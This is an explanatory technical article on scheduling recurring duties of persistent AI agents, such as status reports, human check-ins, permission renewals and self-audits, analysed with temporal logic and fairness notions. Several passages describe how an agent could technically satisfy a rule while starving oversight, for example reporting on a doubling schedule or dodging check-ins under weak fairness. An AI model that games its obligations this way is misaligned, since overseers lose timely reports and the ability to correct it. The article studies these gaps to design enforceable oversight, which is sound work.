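# Keeping several recurring obligations satisfied over long AI agent deployments

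## Persistent agents and the duties that never finish

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, such as sending email, running commands or editing files, towards a goal that a person has set. Many agents stop after finishing one task, but a persistent agent has no planned end. It runs repeatedly, saves its state between runs, and may stay in service for months. Consumer versions arrived in 2026, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that both keep working after the user closes the chat.

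Besides its ordinary work, a persistent agent usually has recurring obligations that continue for as long as it runs, such as reporting its status, checking in with a human, renewing its permissions or auditing its own logs. Each is easy to do once, but keeping up with all of them for months is harder because they compete with each other and with the agent's main work, and because the agent cannot see its whole history at once.

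### How a persistent agent runs

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an agent that looks "always-on" to the user spends most of its time asleep, with no model running. When an event arrives, the agent works on it inside a session (the transcript of messages and tool calls), records what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each such stretch of work a run. The model is surrounded by five parts: an inbox for events, timers, a memory, a set of permissions, and an outbox that carries results to the user. The inbox is needed because, if sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event entirely. Instead, every source writes to the inbox, which is a durable list, and a worker process takes events from it.

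Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents built on the same cycle. They go dormant after about two minutes without work and wake on a web request, an inbound email, a call from another program or a stored alarm. When an agent goes dormant, it keeps whatever it has written to its database but loses variables and timers held only in working memory. A standing duty such as a daily check therefore needs a schedule in the database, which will wake the agent the next morning. An ordinary in-memory timer would be lost the first time the agent went dormant.

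Some persistent agents run continuously. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) is an experimental framework in which the model produces one thought after another around the clock and receives messages from people as observations in the same stream. There is no checklist unless the agent makes one. Such an agent has far more occasions to perform a standing duty than one that runs intermittently, but nothing outside the model reminds it to do so.

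During a run, the model can read only what is in its context window, a limited span of input text. Each action and result adds to that text, so a long session fills the window. The software can then cut off the oldest part or use compaction, which replaces the earlier transcript with a shorter summary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, say the summary should keep the constraints still in force, the open decisions and the state of finished work. They warn that errors in the summary are silent, build on one another and can't be repaired once the original history is gone. An instruction to report every Friday, given once in conversation, can be lost this way.

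The remedy is to record the duty outside the context window. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and a scheduler, prompts the agent to save important information to disk just before compaction. That helps only if the agent recognises the duty as important. A file that the software loads every time, or a timer that fires automatically, depends less on the model's judgement.

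### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

OpenClaw's original design offered both. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the defaults in early 2026. Every 30 minutes, in a periodic wake-up called a heartbeat, the software started a turn in the agent's main session and told it to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If something needed attention, the agent acted or sent a message. Otherwise, it replied with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw hid from the owner. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's earlier documentation has three lines: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in lightly with the human in the daytime if nothing else is pending, and note what is missing when a task is blocked. The standard prompt also told the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. A heartbeat therefore did not prompt the agent to carry out a duty that its owner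 had mentioned in conversation but never added to the file.

A scheduled job, or cron job (after the Unix program that runs commands at set times), has its own prompt and schedule, such as a briefing at seven every morning. It can run in a separate session. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, every job in the Hermes agent starts without conversation history, although the agent's long-term memory files do load. The agent cannot ask a clarifying question during the job, so the prompt has to contain everything the job needs.

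The two mechanisms differ in what keeps track of time. At a plain heartbeat, the model reads a list and works out which items are due. With separate jobs, ordinary code tracks when each duty is due and the model only has to do the work. OpenClaw moved from the first arrangement towards the second. At one stage, the checklist could hold tasks with their own intervals, such as an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours, and the software put only the due tasks into the prompt. In the release described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, heartbeats moved to the general scheduler and the software stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md. A new installation now gets a single "Proactive check" job, which still runs every 30 minutes by default and still uses a silent reply. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* tells users to put other recurring work in separate jobs. It also says that a deleted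 check stays deleted after a restart or configuration reload.

A timer in code can fail too. In Shapira and colleagues' two-week laboratory trial, both heartbeats and cron jobs were buggy, and scheduled tasks frequently did not fire. Someone had to notice and then either restart the job or message the agent to "check email". An upgrade during the trial fixed part of this, and later releases heavily reworked the scheduler, so the trial is poor evidence of how often current software fails. It does show that a duty can stop even when the model is working well.

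### The parts of a recurring obligation

Anthropic gives a typical standing instruction for its Claude model: every weekday at 9am, read the open threads in a chat channel, check the linked tickets, and post a one-line status for each item. The duty falls due once each weekday, and each occasion is one instance of it. The trigger here is a time, 9am, but a trigger can also be an event, such as a new software release. The act is the reading, checking and posting, and the evidence of completion is the post in the channel. A full specification would also need a deadline, which this instruction lacks, so it is unclear whether a post at 4pm still counts as that day's status. For a team that plans its day at 9:30am, it doesn't, and an agent that posts at 4pm every day would be useless to that team even though it had performed every instance.

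Recording whether a recurring task was done deserves as much care as scheduling it. Under the silent-reply convention, an owner who hears nothing has to open the session transcript or run history to find out whether there was nothing to report or the heartbeat never ran. OpenClaw updated an interval task's "last run" time once the heartbeat had reached its normal reply, so the timestamp proved that the run had ended, but not that the agent had checked the inbox. Newer schedulers keep more detailed records. Nous Research's scheduler distinguishes a job that ran and delivered its result from one that ran but whose output never reached its target. Even a record of successful delivery doesn't show whether the report was true.

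Three other kinds of instruction look similar and behave differently:

- **A one-off deferred task** ends with its first success. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a request such as "remind me at 3pm to push the release branch" creates a task that deletes itself after it fires, as Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains.
- **A prohibition**, such as "never delete a backup", asks for nothing to happen. An agent that sits idle keeps every prohibition and fails every recurring duty.
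- **A goal that can be finished** has a condition that ends the work. Claude Code has a separate command for this, which keeps a session going turn after turn until the condition holds. A recurring duty has no such condition while the agent remains in service.

Tools built for finite work can easily treat an ongoing duty as a task to finish. When Claude Code sets its own pace for a repeated prompt, Claude may end the loop once it judges the task complete. The tool's recurring tasks also expire seven days after they are created, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. This default is sensible for watching a software build, but a log audit on the same timer would stop after a week even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic directs users who need longer-lasting schedules to its other scheduling options.

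### An agent with four duties

One example is an agent that maintains a company's servers. It installs updates, restarts failed services and clears full disks. Each run is one time step, and the agent has four standing duties.

| Duty | Due at least every | Act | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | 4 steps | Tell the operations team what changed, what failed and what is pending | A report the team received and can compare with the servers |
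| Human check-in | 6 steps | Put open decisions to the responsible engineer | The engineer's answer |
| Permission renewal | 8 steps | Request continued access before the current access expires | A permission with a later expiry time |
| Log audit | 12 steps | Read the agent's own logs since the last audit and look for errors or unauthorised actions | Written findings, with the range of entries they cover |

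"Every 4 steps" means the next report comes no more than 4 steps after the last one. If the agent wakes every half hour, the team gets a report at least every two hours, and an audit takes place at least every six hours. Determining whether all four duties fit into one agent's time is a scheduling problem.

If the status reports stop, the operations team keeps acting on outdated information. A backup may have been failing since Tuesday, and the people who could fix it have no reason to check. The team might notice the missing reports, but only if someone expects them and keeps track of whether they arrive.

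The check-in protects against a different fault, an agent that works competently on the wrong thing. Without one, an agent may keep repairing a server for weeks after the company has decided to retire it, because nobody told the agent. A check-in at fixed intervals also does not depend on the agent knowing when to ask. Shapira and colleagues judged that the agents in their trial could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner, even though the same agents often asked for detailed instructions when they had been told to act on their own.

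A missed permission renewal is noticed soonest. The access expires, the next command fails, and an update may stop halfway across a group of servers. That is disruptive, but it is visible and stops the agent. If the company had granted access without an expiry date, a forgotten renewal would interrupt nothing, and the agent would keep permissions that no one had reconsidered since the first day.

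When an agent stops auditing its logs, the lapse is harder to notice than a lapse in the other three duties, because nothing breaks that day. Errors and intrusions stay unread in the logs, along with the records of the other duties. Someone auditing the logs would discover, for example, that the last four check-ins went to an engineer who has left the company.

### What happens to a missed instance

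No agent performs every instance of a recurring duty on time, so each duty needs a rule for missed instances. The rule can let a missed instance lapse, in which case the agent waits for the next one. It can carry the instance over, so the agent performs it late. Or it can let missed instances accumulate, so the agent owes each one separately.

Suppose the server agent has just performed all four duties when an outage takes it down for 12 steps. On a fixed timetable it misses three reports, two check-ins, one renewal and one audit. Making up all seven would be wasteful, so a sensible rule for this agent is to perform each duty once when it returns, extended to cover what it missed. One report on the whole outage serves the team better than three, and asking the engineer the same questions twice achieves nothing. The audit has to cover a wider range of logs than usual, because reading only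 the latest 12 steps could miss the point where something went wrong. The agent may not be able to renew its permission in the usual way, since the permission has probably expired and someone must grant a new one.

Existing schedulers mostly follow something close to that rule. If a task in Claude Code falls due several times while Claude is busy, it runs once when Claude becomes idle. Nous Research's scheduler allows a grace period of half the interval between runs, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours, so a daily 9am job that starts by 11am is only counted as late. After the grace period, the scheduler merges the backlog into one catch-up run. If the operator has turned catch-up off, it skips the missed run and logs the reason. The scheduler cannot expand what a catch-up run covers, so the job's prompt has to tell the agent to cover everything since the last successful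 run.

OpenClaw lets some instances of a recurring job lapse. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, an owner can restrict a job to certain hours of the day. A one-off job that falls due outside those hours waits until they begin, while a recurring job skips that instance and waits for its next scheduled time. A half-hourly check limited to 08:00–22:00 therefore runs at 21:30 and not again until 08:00, leaving a gap of ten and a half hours in a duty its owner may think of as running every 30 minutes.

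Other rules can end a duty altogether. OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs and gives notice of how to switch it back on, so the duty resumes only if someone reads the notice and does so. Another option makes a job wait until the whole agent is idle, and OpenClaw warns that on a busy shared agent such work "may defer indefinitely". In that case, which computer scientists call starvation, the agent is always busy with other work and never performs the duty again, even though the job is still listed as active and no run has been cancelled.

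## "Infinitely often" and "within a fixed time"

On any given day, a duty an agent is still putting off looks the same as one it will never perform again. A rule against starvation therefore has to cover the whole deployment, including the part still to come. Temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about sequences of states, makes such rules exact. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in work on verifying LLM agents.

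### Safety, liveness and the operators G and F

The theory describes a run as an infinite trace with one entry for each step, although real agents eventually stop. In *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on concurrent programs, Lamport defends this idealisation by comparing it to the set of all integers, which is convenient to reason about even though nobody could write them all down. He treats a run that ends as if its last state repeated forever.

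*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as the set of traces that comply with it. A property is a safety property if every non-compliant trace contains a point after which no continuation would make it comply. "Never delete a backup" is a safety property, because once the agent has deleted one, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still comply. "Send a report some day" is a liveness property, because an agent that has sent nothing for ten years could still send one tomorrow.

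Many practical rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which applies temporal logic to the plans of AI agents, gives an example from a security operations centre: an incident ticket must exist at every step, and the agent must resolve or escalate it before finishing. The first requirement is the safety part and the second is the liveness part. If a run finishes, the liveness part can be checked at the end, but a persistent agent's standing duties have no end at which to check them.

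Temporal logic builds these rules from two operators. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. One operator can go inside the other, and the order matters:

| Formula | Meaning when p is "the agent sends a status report at this step" |
|---|---|
| G p | The agent reports at every step |
| F p | The agent reports at least once |
| GF p | At every step, a report still lies ahead (or is happening now) |
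| FG p | From some step on, the agent reports at every step |

GF p means that the agent reports infinitely often. If it sent only finitely many reports, there would be none after some step, and GF p would be false. If it sends infinitely many, every step has a later report, so GF p is true. The negation of GF p is FG(not p), which means that from some step on the agent never reports. This is starvation, so requiring GF p is the same as forbidding the report from starving.

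### One formula for each duty

The server agent has four duties and needs a formula for each, joined by ∧, which means "and":

GF report ∧ GF check-in ∧ GF renewal ∧ GF audit

Lamport's tutorial likewise requires that each program competing for a shared resource separately get its turn infinitely often. Putting the whole list under a single GF would not be enough. GF(report ∨ audit) is true of an agent that reports every hour and never audits its logs. GF(report ∧ audit) is too strict because it requires the agent to do both in the same step, infinitely often. An agent that does one thing per step could never satisfy it, even by alternating the two duties forever.

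For some duties, the owner does want two events to coincide. A check-in succeeds only if the agent asks while the engineer is there to answer. If the agent asks every night and the engineer is at work every day, each event happens infinitely often but no question ever gets an answer. *Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) analyses a small program with the same structure, in which one process flips a variable x between true and false and another keeps adding 1 to a counter y. As long as both processes keep getting turns, x is true infinitely often and y is even infinitely often, but the two conditions need not hold at the same time. They do hold at the same time infinitely often if the processes take strict turns.

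FG is also a poor fit for standing duties because two FG duties can conflict. FG report describes an agent that eventually does nothing but report, and FG audit describes one that eventually does nothing but audit. An agent that does one thing per step can achieve either from any starting point, but not both. Alpern and Schneider use a pair of properties of this form in one of their proofs, and they note that two liveness properties together need not form a liveness property. GF duties do not conflict this way. An agent could satisfy ten thousand of them by rotating through the list, and every formula would be true even though the agent performed each duty only once every ten thousand steps.

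### Reports at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16

GF sets no limit on how rarely an agent may perform a duty. Suppose an agent sends its status report at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. There is always a larger power of two, so another report always lies ahead and GF report is true. The nth report comes at step 2ⁿ⁻¹. If each step lasts a minute, the operations team receives eleven reports on the first day, three more in the rest of the first week and six more in the rest of the first year. The twenty-first arrives after about two years, and the thirtieth, at step 536,870,912, arrives after about 1,020 years.

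An evaluator who watched this agent for its first hour would see six reports and might well be satisfied. A slower drift is even harder to spot. Alur and Henzinger give a schedule in which one process waits one turn, then two, then three, and so on. With one-minute turns, status reports on that schedule would be less than an hour apart throughout the first day and about 17 hours apart by the end of the first year. These gaps also grow without limit, and GF report is still true.

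The standard automata for checking such formulas also ignore how many steps pass between visits to a state. They accept or reject a run according to which states it visits infinitely often (Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman, 2010, *Promptness in ω-regular automata*).

### Limits that are known and limits that merely exist

The obvious repair is to name a number. Bounded recurrence requires that no gap exceed B steps, or in other words that every stretch of B consecutive steps contain a performance of the duty. In symbols, F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps. A gap of at most B steps corresponds to G F≤(B−1) p, because the current step counts as one of the B. With the server agent's limits of 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps, the rule becomes:

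G F≤3 report ∧ G F≤5 check-in ∧ G F≤7 renewal ∧ G F≤11 audit

Designers do not always know what time limit to set. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007) point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* that the limit may depend on a system that hasn't been built yet, or be so large that it makes the specification unwieldy. They write that, in practice, designers state the unbounded formula and read it as if it had a limit. Two weaker notions make that reading precise without specifying the limit.

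Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness requires each run to have some limit of its own. For GF p, there must be a number k such that every k consecutive steps of the run contain a p. The doubling agent fails because its gaps eventually exceed any k. An agent that reports every 500 steps passes, and so does one that reports every 500 million. Alur and Henzinger wanted an assumption for proofs about processors whose speeds are unknown but stay within fixed limits, so they needed only the existence of a limit. Under ordinary fairness, no protocol can guarantee that processes in an asynchronous network reach agreement if one of them may fail, but Alur and Henzinger give a protocol that guarantees it under finitary fairness.

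Promptness, which Kupferman and colleagues introduced, is stricter than finitary fairness because a single limit must hold for every run of the system. Suppose an agent reads its reporting interval from a settings file, where its owner can enter any whole number. Each run has a limit, so the agent satisfies finitary fairness, but no single limit covers every possible run, so the agent is not prompt. If the software capped the interval at 10,000 steps, the agent would be prompt, even if only its developer knew about the cap.

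Kupferman and colleagues test for promptness by dividing each run into alternating green and red blocks and requiring every awaited event to arrive within two blocks, so they don't have to search for the time limit itself. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k steps. Because the system is finite, they can then show that block lengths can have a limit. In the usual measure of computational difficulty, checking a finite-state system for promptness is no harder than checking an ordinary temporal formula.

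A guarantee that a standing duty is met infinitely often sometimes implies that it is met within a fixed time. Alur and Henzinger prove that a scheduler with finitely many states that never starves a process must have a limit on its gaps. If a scheduler with n states could go more than n steps without a report, it would visit some state twice in that time. It could then repeat that loop forever and never report again, which contradicts the assumption that it never starves the duty. The argument does not extend to every liveness formula. Kupferman and colleagues describe a three-state system in which a condition q eventually holds for good on every run. The system can stay in its first state for any number of steps before the one step at which q fails, so no limit on the wait covers all runs.

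The limit that this proof supplies may be too large to be useful. A program with one kilobyte of memory has up to 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so its limit could be a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The proof also assumes that the program makes no random choices, whereas language models usually choose their output by random sampling. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step is fair with probability 1 but has a limit on its gaps with probability 0, because runs of tails of every length will eventually occur.

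Such an agent could still be useful. If it tossed a coin each minute to decide whether to report, its longest gap over a year would typically be about 19 minutes, and the chance of any gap above 30 minutes would be roughly 1 in 4,000. Yet it fails finitary fairness, which an agent that reports once every 500 million steps satisfies. A sensible rule for an agent that acts partly at random therefore specifies a maximum gap, a period and an acceptable probability of exceeding that gap during the period. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise describes safety for such agents in general as "a matter of probability".

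### Dijkstra's void obligation

None of GF, finitary fairness and promptness gives the operations team a date after which it may complain. Edsger Dijkstra objected to fairness itself on this ground in *Position paper on "fairness"* (1987), where he calls an obligation void if nobody could detect a failure to meet it. He writes that he could easily promise to think of someone at least three times a week, because no one could ever show that he hadn't.

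His main example is a short program that prints any number of zeros, then a one, and stops. Only a fair scheduler guarantees that it won't print zeros forever. Suppose a programming language's definition promises customers this guarantee. One supplier's version always prints the one immediately. A customer who never sees a zero complains, and the supplier blames bad luck, which is a valid defence because the program is allowed to print no zeros. The supplier then changes the scheduler so that the program prints only zeros, forever. The supplier knows this breaks the contract, but the customer can't prove it from the output, because a one could still follow any number of zeros.

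Dijkstra contrasts this with a roulette wheel. A dissatisfied buyer can never prove that the wheel is biased, but enough spins can make bias very probable. Fairness is not a statement about probability, so the customer's experiments provide no evidence either way. He concludes that fairness, "being an unworkable notion, can be ignored with impunity".

Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would dismiss termination, the requirement that a program eventually stop, because nobody can refute that by watching a program for a finite time either. Lamport had also written a parody, a supposed early draft of Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness". In *EWD 1013*, a note named after Dijkstra's manuscript number, Lamport recalls showing the parody only to a couple of friends because he feared offending Dijkstra. He later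 said the published reply had left out the real argument for fairness, that it helps people reason about concurrent systems.

The comparison with termination is a good answer to the charge that fairness is unworkable, since few computer scientists would give up proving that their programs stop. It is a much weaker defense of fairness as a term in a contract, because a customer who pays for a calculation that will finish "eventually" can't enforce that promise either. Termination can also be confirmed once the program stops, whereas no finite record can confirm GF report, because the latest report may be the last. A monitor for this formula would therefore return "undecided" for as long as the agent ran.

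The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Dijkstra was willing to accept fairness in abstract programs, where the programmer is proving a theorem and nobody has to build anything. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) concedes that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because real systems do not run forever. He treats liveness as an approximation of what people want. They want a program to finish within 100 years, but proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing, so they prove that it finishes eventually. That proof gives no time limit, but it rules out an infinite loop.

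### The status report as a test case

Suppose a company instructs its agent that "there must always be another status report eventually". It is now December, and the operations team last heard from the agent in March. An agent on the doubling schedule could still be complying, and its record so far could be identical to that of an agent that has breached the rule by stopping for good. The team therefore can't show that a breach has occurred. Dijkstra is right about this kind of rule. Its owner could never enforce it, so it should not stand alone in an agent's instructions.

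An engineer who can read the scheduler's code is in a better position than the team because, as Lamport notes in the tutorial, someone who knows which algorithm is running may be able to infer that it will never reach a certain state. For example, OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs. The engineer can write the scheduler down as a small finite-state model and check GF report against it. The check fails with a counterexample in which ten runs fail, nobody acts on the notice and no report ever follows. The engineer doesn't need to choose a deadline to find this fault, and no deadline, however long, would remove it.

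Schneider and Lamport have the better case on using fairness to find faults in a design. However, the check can show that the scheduler will keep waking the agent, but not that the language model will then write the report. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that the randomness of language models breaks assumptions that the classical methods rely on.

### Why a fixed limit makes breaches visible

When the rule sets a fixed time limit, a finite record can show that the agent has broken it. Suppose the agent owes a report at least every 4 steps and last reported at step 20. If it sends nothing at steps 21 to 24, it has broken the rule, and a report at step 25 cannot undo this. Nothing the agent does after step 24 can make the full record comply, which is what Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property requires. For the same reason, Alur and Henzinger class the set of schedules that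 meet any fixed limit k as a safety property.

Finitary fairness, which only requires that some limit exist, is still a liveness property. After a silence of a million steps, the agent could start reporting at every step, and the whole run would have a limit of just over a million. Knowing that a limit exists therefore doesn't help an owner catch a lapse, because the owner needs to know what the limit is.

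The time limit also has to be short enough to be useful. Lamport observes that "in less than a billion years" is already a safety property, since a finite record could in principle show a violation. For the status report, the limit should depend on how long the team can safely go without news.

A fixed limit also relies on time moving forward. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, and explains this by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. With a persistent agent, that condition can fail if the limit counts the agent's own steps. An agent that crashes on Friday night takes no steps all weekend, so on Monday its record contains no gap longer than 4 steps. Lamport likewise warns against assuming that each step in a trace represents time advancing. The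 owner should therefore state the limit in hours and measure it with a clock outside the agent, so that an agent idle past the limit breaks the rule.

A single late report makes G F≤3 report false for the whole deployment, so the formula cannot distinguish an agent that was late once from one that never reported again. GF report is too lenient, since it stays true through any finite number of missed reports as long as the agent resumes. An owner does better to judge each due report against the time limit and count the breaches. GF is still the right formula for checking that the scheduler's design never lets a crash or backlog stop the reports permanently. Neither formula accounts for an agent that was unable to act, such as one whose check-in fell due while the only engineer who could answer was on leave.

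## Weak and strong fairness: duties that can be done only sometimes

An agent cannot check in with an engineer who is asleep, or renew a permission while the permission service is down. Fairness therefore requires an agent to perform a duty only if it had the opportunity. The main versions differ in how much opportunity the agent must have had before a failure counts against it.

### Enabled actions and three conditions

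An action is enabled in a state if the agent could take it next. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi's *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981) models a concurrent program as several processes acting on a shared state. Each process has a function that gives the states it could produce next, and the process is enabled when there is at least one such state. For the server agent, a log audit is enabled whenever the agent is free and can read the logs. A check-in also needs the engineer to be there.

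| Condition | Formula for an action a | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional fairness | GF a | The agent takes a infinitely often |
| Weak fairness | FG enabled → GF a | If a stays enabled from some point on, the agent takes it infinitely often |
| Strong fairness | GF enabled → GF a | If a is enabled infinitely often, the agent takes it infinitely often |

Lehmann and colleagues called the unconditional version impartiality, the weak version justice, and the strong version fairness. They wanted to prove that concurrent programs terminate when unfair runs are ignored, but such a proof is worthless if it ignores too many runs. In one of their examples, one process takes a single step and ends, while another adds 1 to a counter forever. No infinite run of this program is impartial, because the first process cannot act infinitely often. Under impartiality the program therefore counts as terminating,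 although it runs forever. Weak fairness avoids this result because a process that has ended is no longer enabled, so it isn't required to act again.

*Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) leaves unconditional fairness out of its survey for a related reason. It includes a notion of fairness only if every finite run has some fair continuation, a requirement called feasibility. If the engineer resigns and nobody takes over, no continuation contains infinitely many check-ins, so the agent breaks GF check-in whatever it does.

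### An engineer who is online for one hour a day

Suppose the engineer who supervises the server agent is online only from 9 to 10 each morning, and the agent wakes every half hour. The agent can then check in at only two of the day's 48 steps, 9:00 and 9:30. It cannot meet the limit of 6 steps between check-ins, because even if it uses every opportunity, it must wait 47 steps from 9:30 one morning to 9:00 the next.

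Suppose this agent never checks in. It is free at 9:00 and 9:30 every day, but each time it picks some other small job, such as clearing a disk. It fails unconditional fairness but satisfies weak fairness, because the engineer logs off every morning at 10 and so a check-in never becomes permanently enabled. The condition FG enabled is therefore false, which makes the weak fairness implication true.

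An agent that permanently stops checking in violates strong fairness. A check-in is enabled twice a day forever, so GF enabled ("enabled infinitely often") is true and the agent must check in infinitely many times. If the engineer resigned, GF enabled would be false and the agent would not have to check in again.

Strong fairness is the best fit of the three here, but like plain GF it sets no limit on the gaps between check-ins. An owner can add a limit counted in opportunities, for example by requiring a check-in during at least one of every two hours that the engineer is online. Proving a breach then requires a record of when the engineer was online as well as the agent's log.

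### When the agent's own work gets in the way

Competing work can interrupt an opportunity, just as the engineer's absence did in the last example. Lehmann and colleagues describe two processes that share a lock, which one of them repeatedly takes and releases. The other process can take the lock only while the lock is free, so it is never continuously enabled, and a weakly fair run can shut it out forever.

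An agent that does one thing at a time can block its own duties in the same way. Suppose an on-call engineer is always reachable, but each server update occupies the agent for three steps, during which it cannot send the engineer a check-in question. If the agent starts a new update whenever it finishes one, the check-in is enabled only between updates, so weak fairness does not require the agent to ever send it.

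The verdict can even depend on how finely the log divides the work. Van Glabbeek and Höfner imagine Alice, who can either answer Bob's call or ring someone else. If ringing someone else is a single step, answering Bob is enabled in every state, so under weak fairness Alice eventually answers. If that step is split into looking up a number and dialling it, answering Bob is not enabled between the two, and weak fairness no longer guarantees that she ever answers. An owner relying on weak fairness could likewise clear an agent of a breach by logging "download update" and "install update" as separate steps.

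Strong fairness doesn't have this problem, but it can require more than a manager would. In another of their examples, a clerk serves three windows and cannot interrupt one customer to serve another. Weak fairness is too lenient here, because it allows the clerk to serve only window 1. Now suppose the clerk serves the windows in turn. Every day a customer comes to window 3 just after the clerk has started at window 1, and leaves just before the clerk finishes at window 2. Strong fairness requires the clerk to serve this customer eventually, because the clerk could do so each day after finishing at window 1. A clerk who keeps serving the windows in turn never will, but a manager might reasonably say that the customer should have waited.

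Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an intermediate condition, which they call strong weak fairness:

(FG requested ∧ GF enabled) → GF a

The request must remain in place continuously from some point on, but the chance to meet it may be intermittent. The table below applies all four conditions to an agent that never checks in. Here "requested" means that the engineer is online and available.

| Situation | Unconditional | Weak | Strong weak | Strong |
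|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer always online, agent always free to ask | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Engineer always online, agent free only between updates | Breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Engineer online one hour a day, agent free at some point in it | Breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Engineer gone for good | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The third row depends on who counts as making the request. If "requested" meant that the agent has decisions waiting for an answer, the request would continue past the engineer's working day, and the agent would be in breach. That seems the better reading for a check-in, since the decisions remain open after the engineer logs off.

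Strong fairness also takes more memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a proof by Fischer and Paterson that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! (n factorial) memory states, whereas a weakly fair one needs only n. A known method keeps the windows in a queue, serves the first one that has a customer and moves it to the back, so it must remember the queue's full order. Ten duties have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a computer can store the current one in 22 bits, so memory is no reason to settle for weak fairness in an agent.

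### Assuming fairness and requiring it

The same fairness formula can serve as a requirement or an assumption. Van Glabbeek and Höfner explain that fairness in a specification requires the implementation to produce only fair runs. When a proof about a system assumes fairness, the result holds only as long as the system behaves fairly. The two uses are easy to confuse with an AI agent. A proof that check-ins will happen is worth little if it assumes that the model chooses fairly among its duties, because that is what the owner wanted to find out.

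Van Glabbeek and Höfner argue that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default. In their example, Bob may call Alice forever without an answer because she has broken up with him, yet every notion of fairness in their survey implies that the call eventually goes through. They write that nothing "in our understanding of the physical universe" supports the belief that trying often enough brings success. They make an exception for protocols that resend lost messages over an unreliable channel, because if the channel might fail forever, no such protocol can be proved correct and an engineer could not check its logic for other faults. Their objection that the assumption is often false differs from Dijkstra's, which was that nobody could detect unfairness.

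Language models choose their output partly at random, which justifies the assumption if the system has finitely many states. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that if every available step in such a system has a fixed positive probability, any outcome that strong fairness of individual steps guarantees will occur with probability 1. With infinitely many states, the probability of the right step can shrink as the run goes on, and an agent whose history keeps growing may be closer to this case. If the chance of a check-in were 1 in 4 on the first morning, 1 in 8 on the second, 1 in 16 on the third and so on, the agent would have about a 58% chance of never checking in.

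They propose justness as a safer assumption. In *Justness*, van Glabbeek (2019) gives the example of Cataline, who is about to eat a croissant in Paris while Alice makes an endless series of phone calls in London. A model that merges both into one sequence of steps contains an infinite run of only phone calls, although nothing prevents Cataline from eating. Justness excludes that run because it requires that once a group of components can take a step that nobody outside the system can block, at least one of them eventually takes part in some step. Justness does not guarantee that Bart, who stands at a crowded bar while the barman keeps serving other people, gets a beer. Fairness does guarantee it, but van Glabbeek thinks that in a real bar Bart might not get one.

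If the log audit runs as a separate process with its own computing time and needs nothing from the main agent, justness is enough to conclude that it will happen. If a single model decides at each turn whether to audit or do something else, the audit is in Bart's position. Any step the model takes satisfies justness, even if it never audits. The owner then needs to require fairness and have something outside the model enforce it.

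A requirement should also cover only what the agent can do alone or with cooperation it can count on. *Reactive Temporal Logic* (van Glabbeek, 2020) describes a vending machine that repeatedly takes a coin and produces a pretzel. Standard temporal logic treats the two steps alike, so both "every coin is followed by a pretzel" and "every pretzel is followed by another coin" hold. Only the first is a reasonable requirement for the machine, because the second depends on a customer. Van Glabbeek's solution is to state with each formula which actions the environment can block. In a check-in, the agent can send the question by itself, but the answer depends on the engineer.

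Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2015), in *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra*, use a game to test whether a fairness requirement is achievable. The environment chooses a starting history and then, at each turn, chooses which blockable actions to allow. The scheduler picks one of the available actions. The requirement is consistent with the system only if the scheduler can always produce a run that meets it. GF check-in fails this test because the environment can keep the engineer offline forever. "If the engineer is online infinitely often, check in infinitely often" passes, provided the engineer answers when online, because the scheduler can check in at every opportunity.

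### Recurring promises on both sides

The last rule has the form "if the environment keeps its recurring promises, the system keeps its own". Generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), extends this to several promises on each side:

(GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (GF s₁ ∧ … ∧ GF sₙ)

Both sides may also contain safety rules. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, explain why the form is popular in reactive synthesis, where a program takes a specification and either builds a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. For GR(1), the time this takes grows with the square of the number of states, which is far cheaper than for temporal logic in general. A specification for the server agent might read:

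(GF engineer online ∧ GF permission service up) → (GF report ∧ GF check-in ∧ GF renewal ∧ GF audit)

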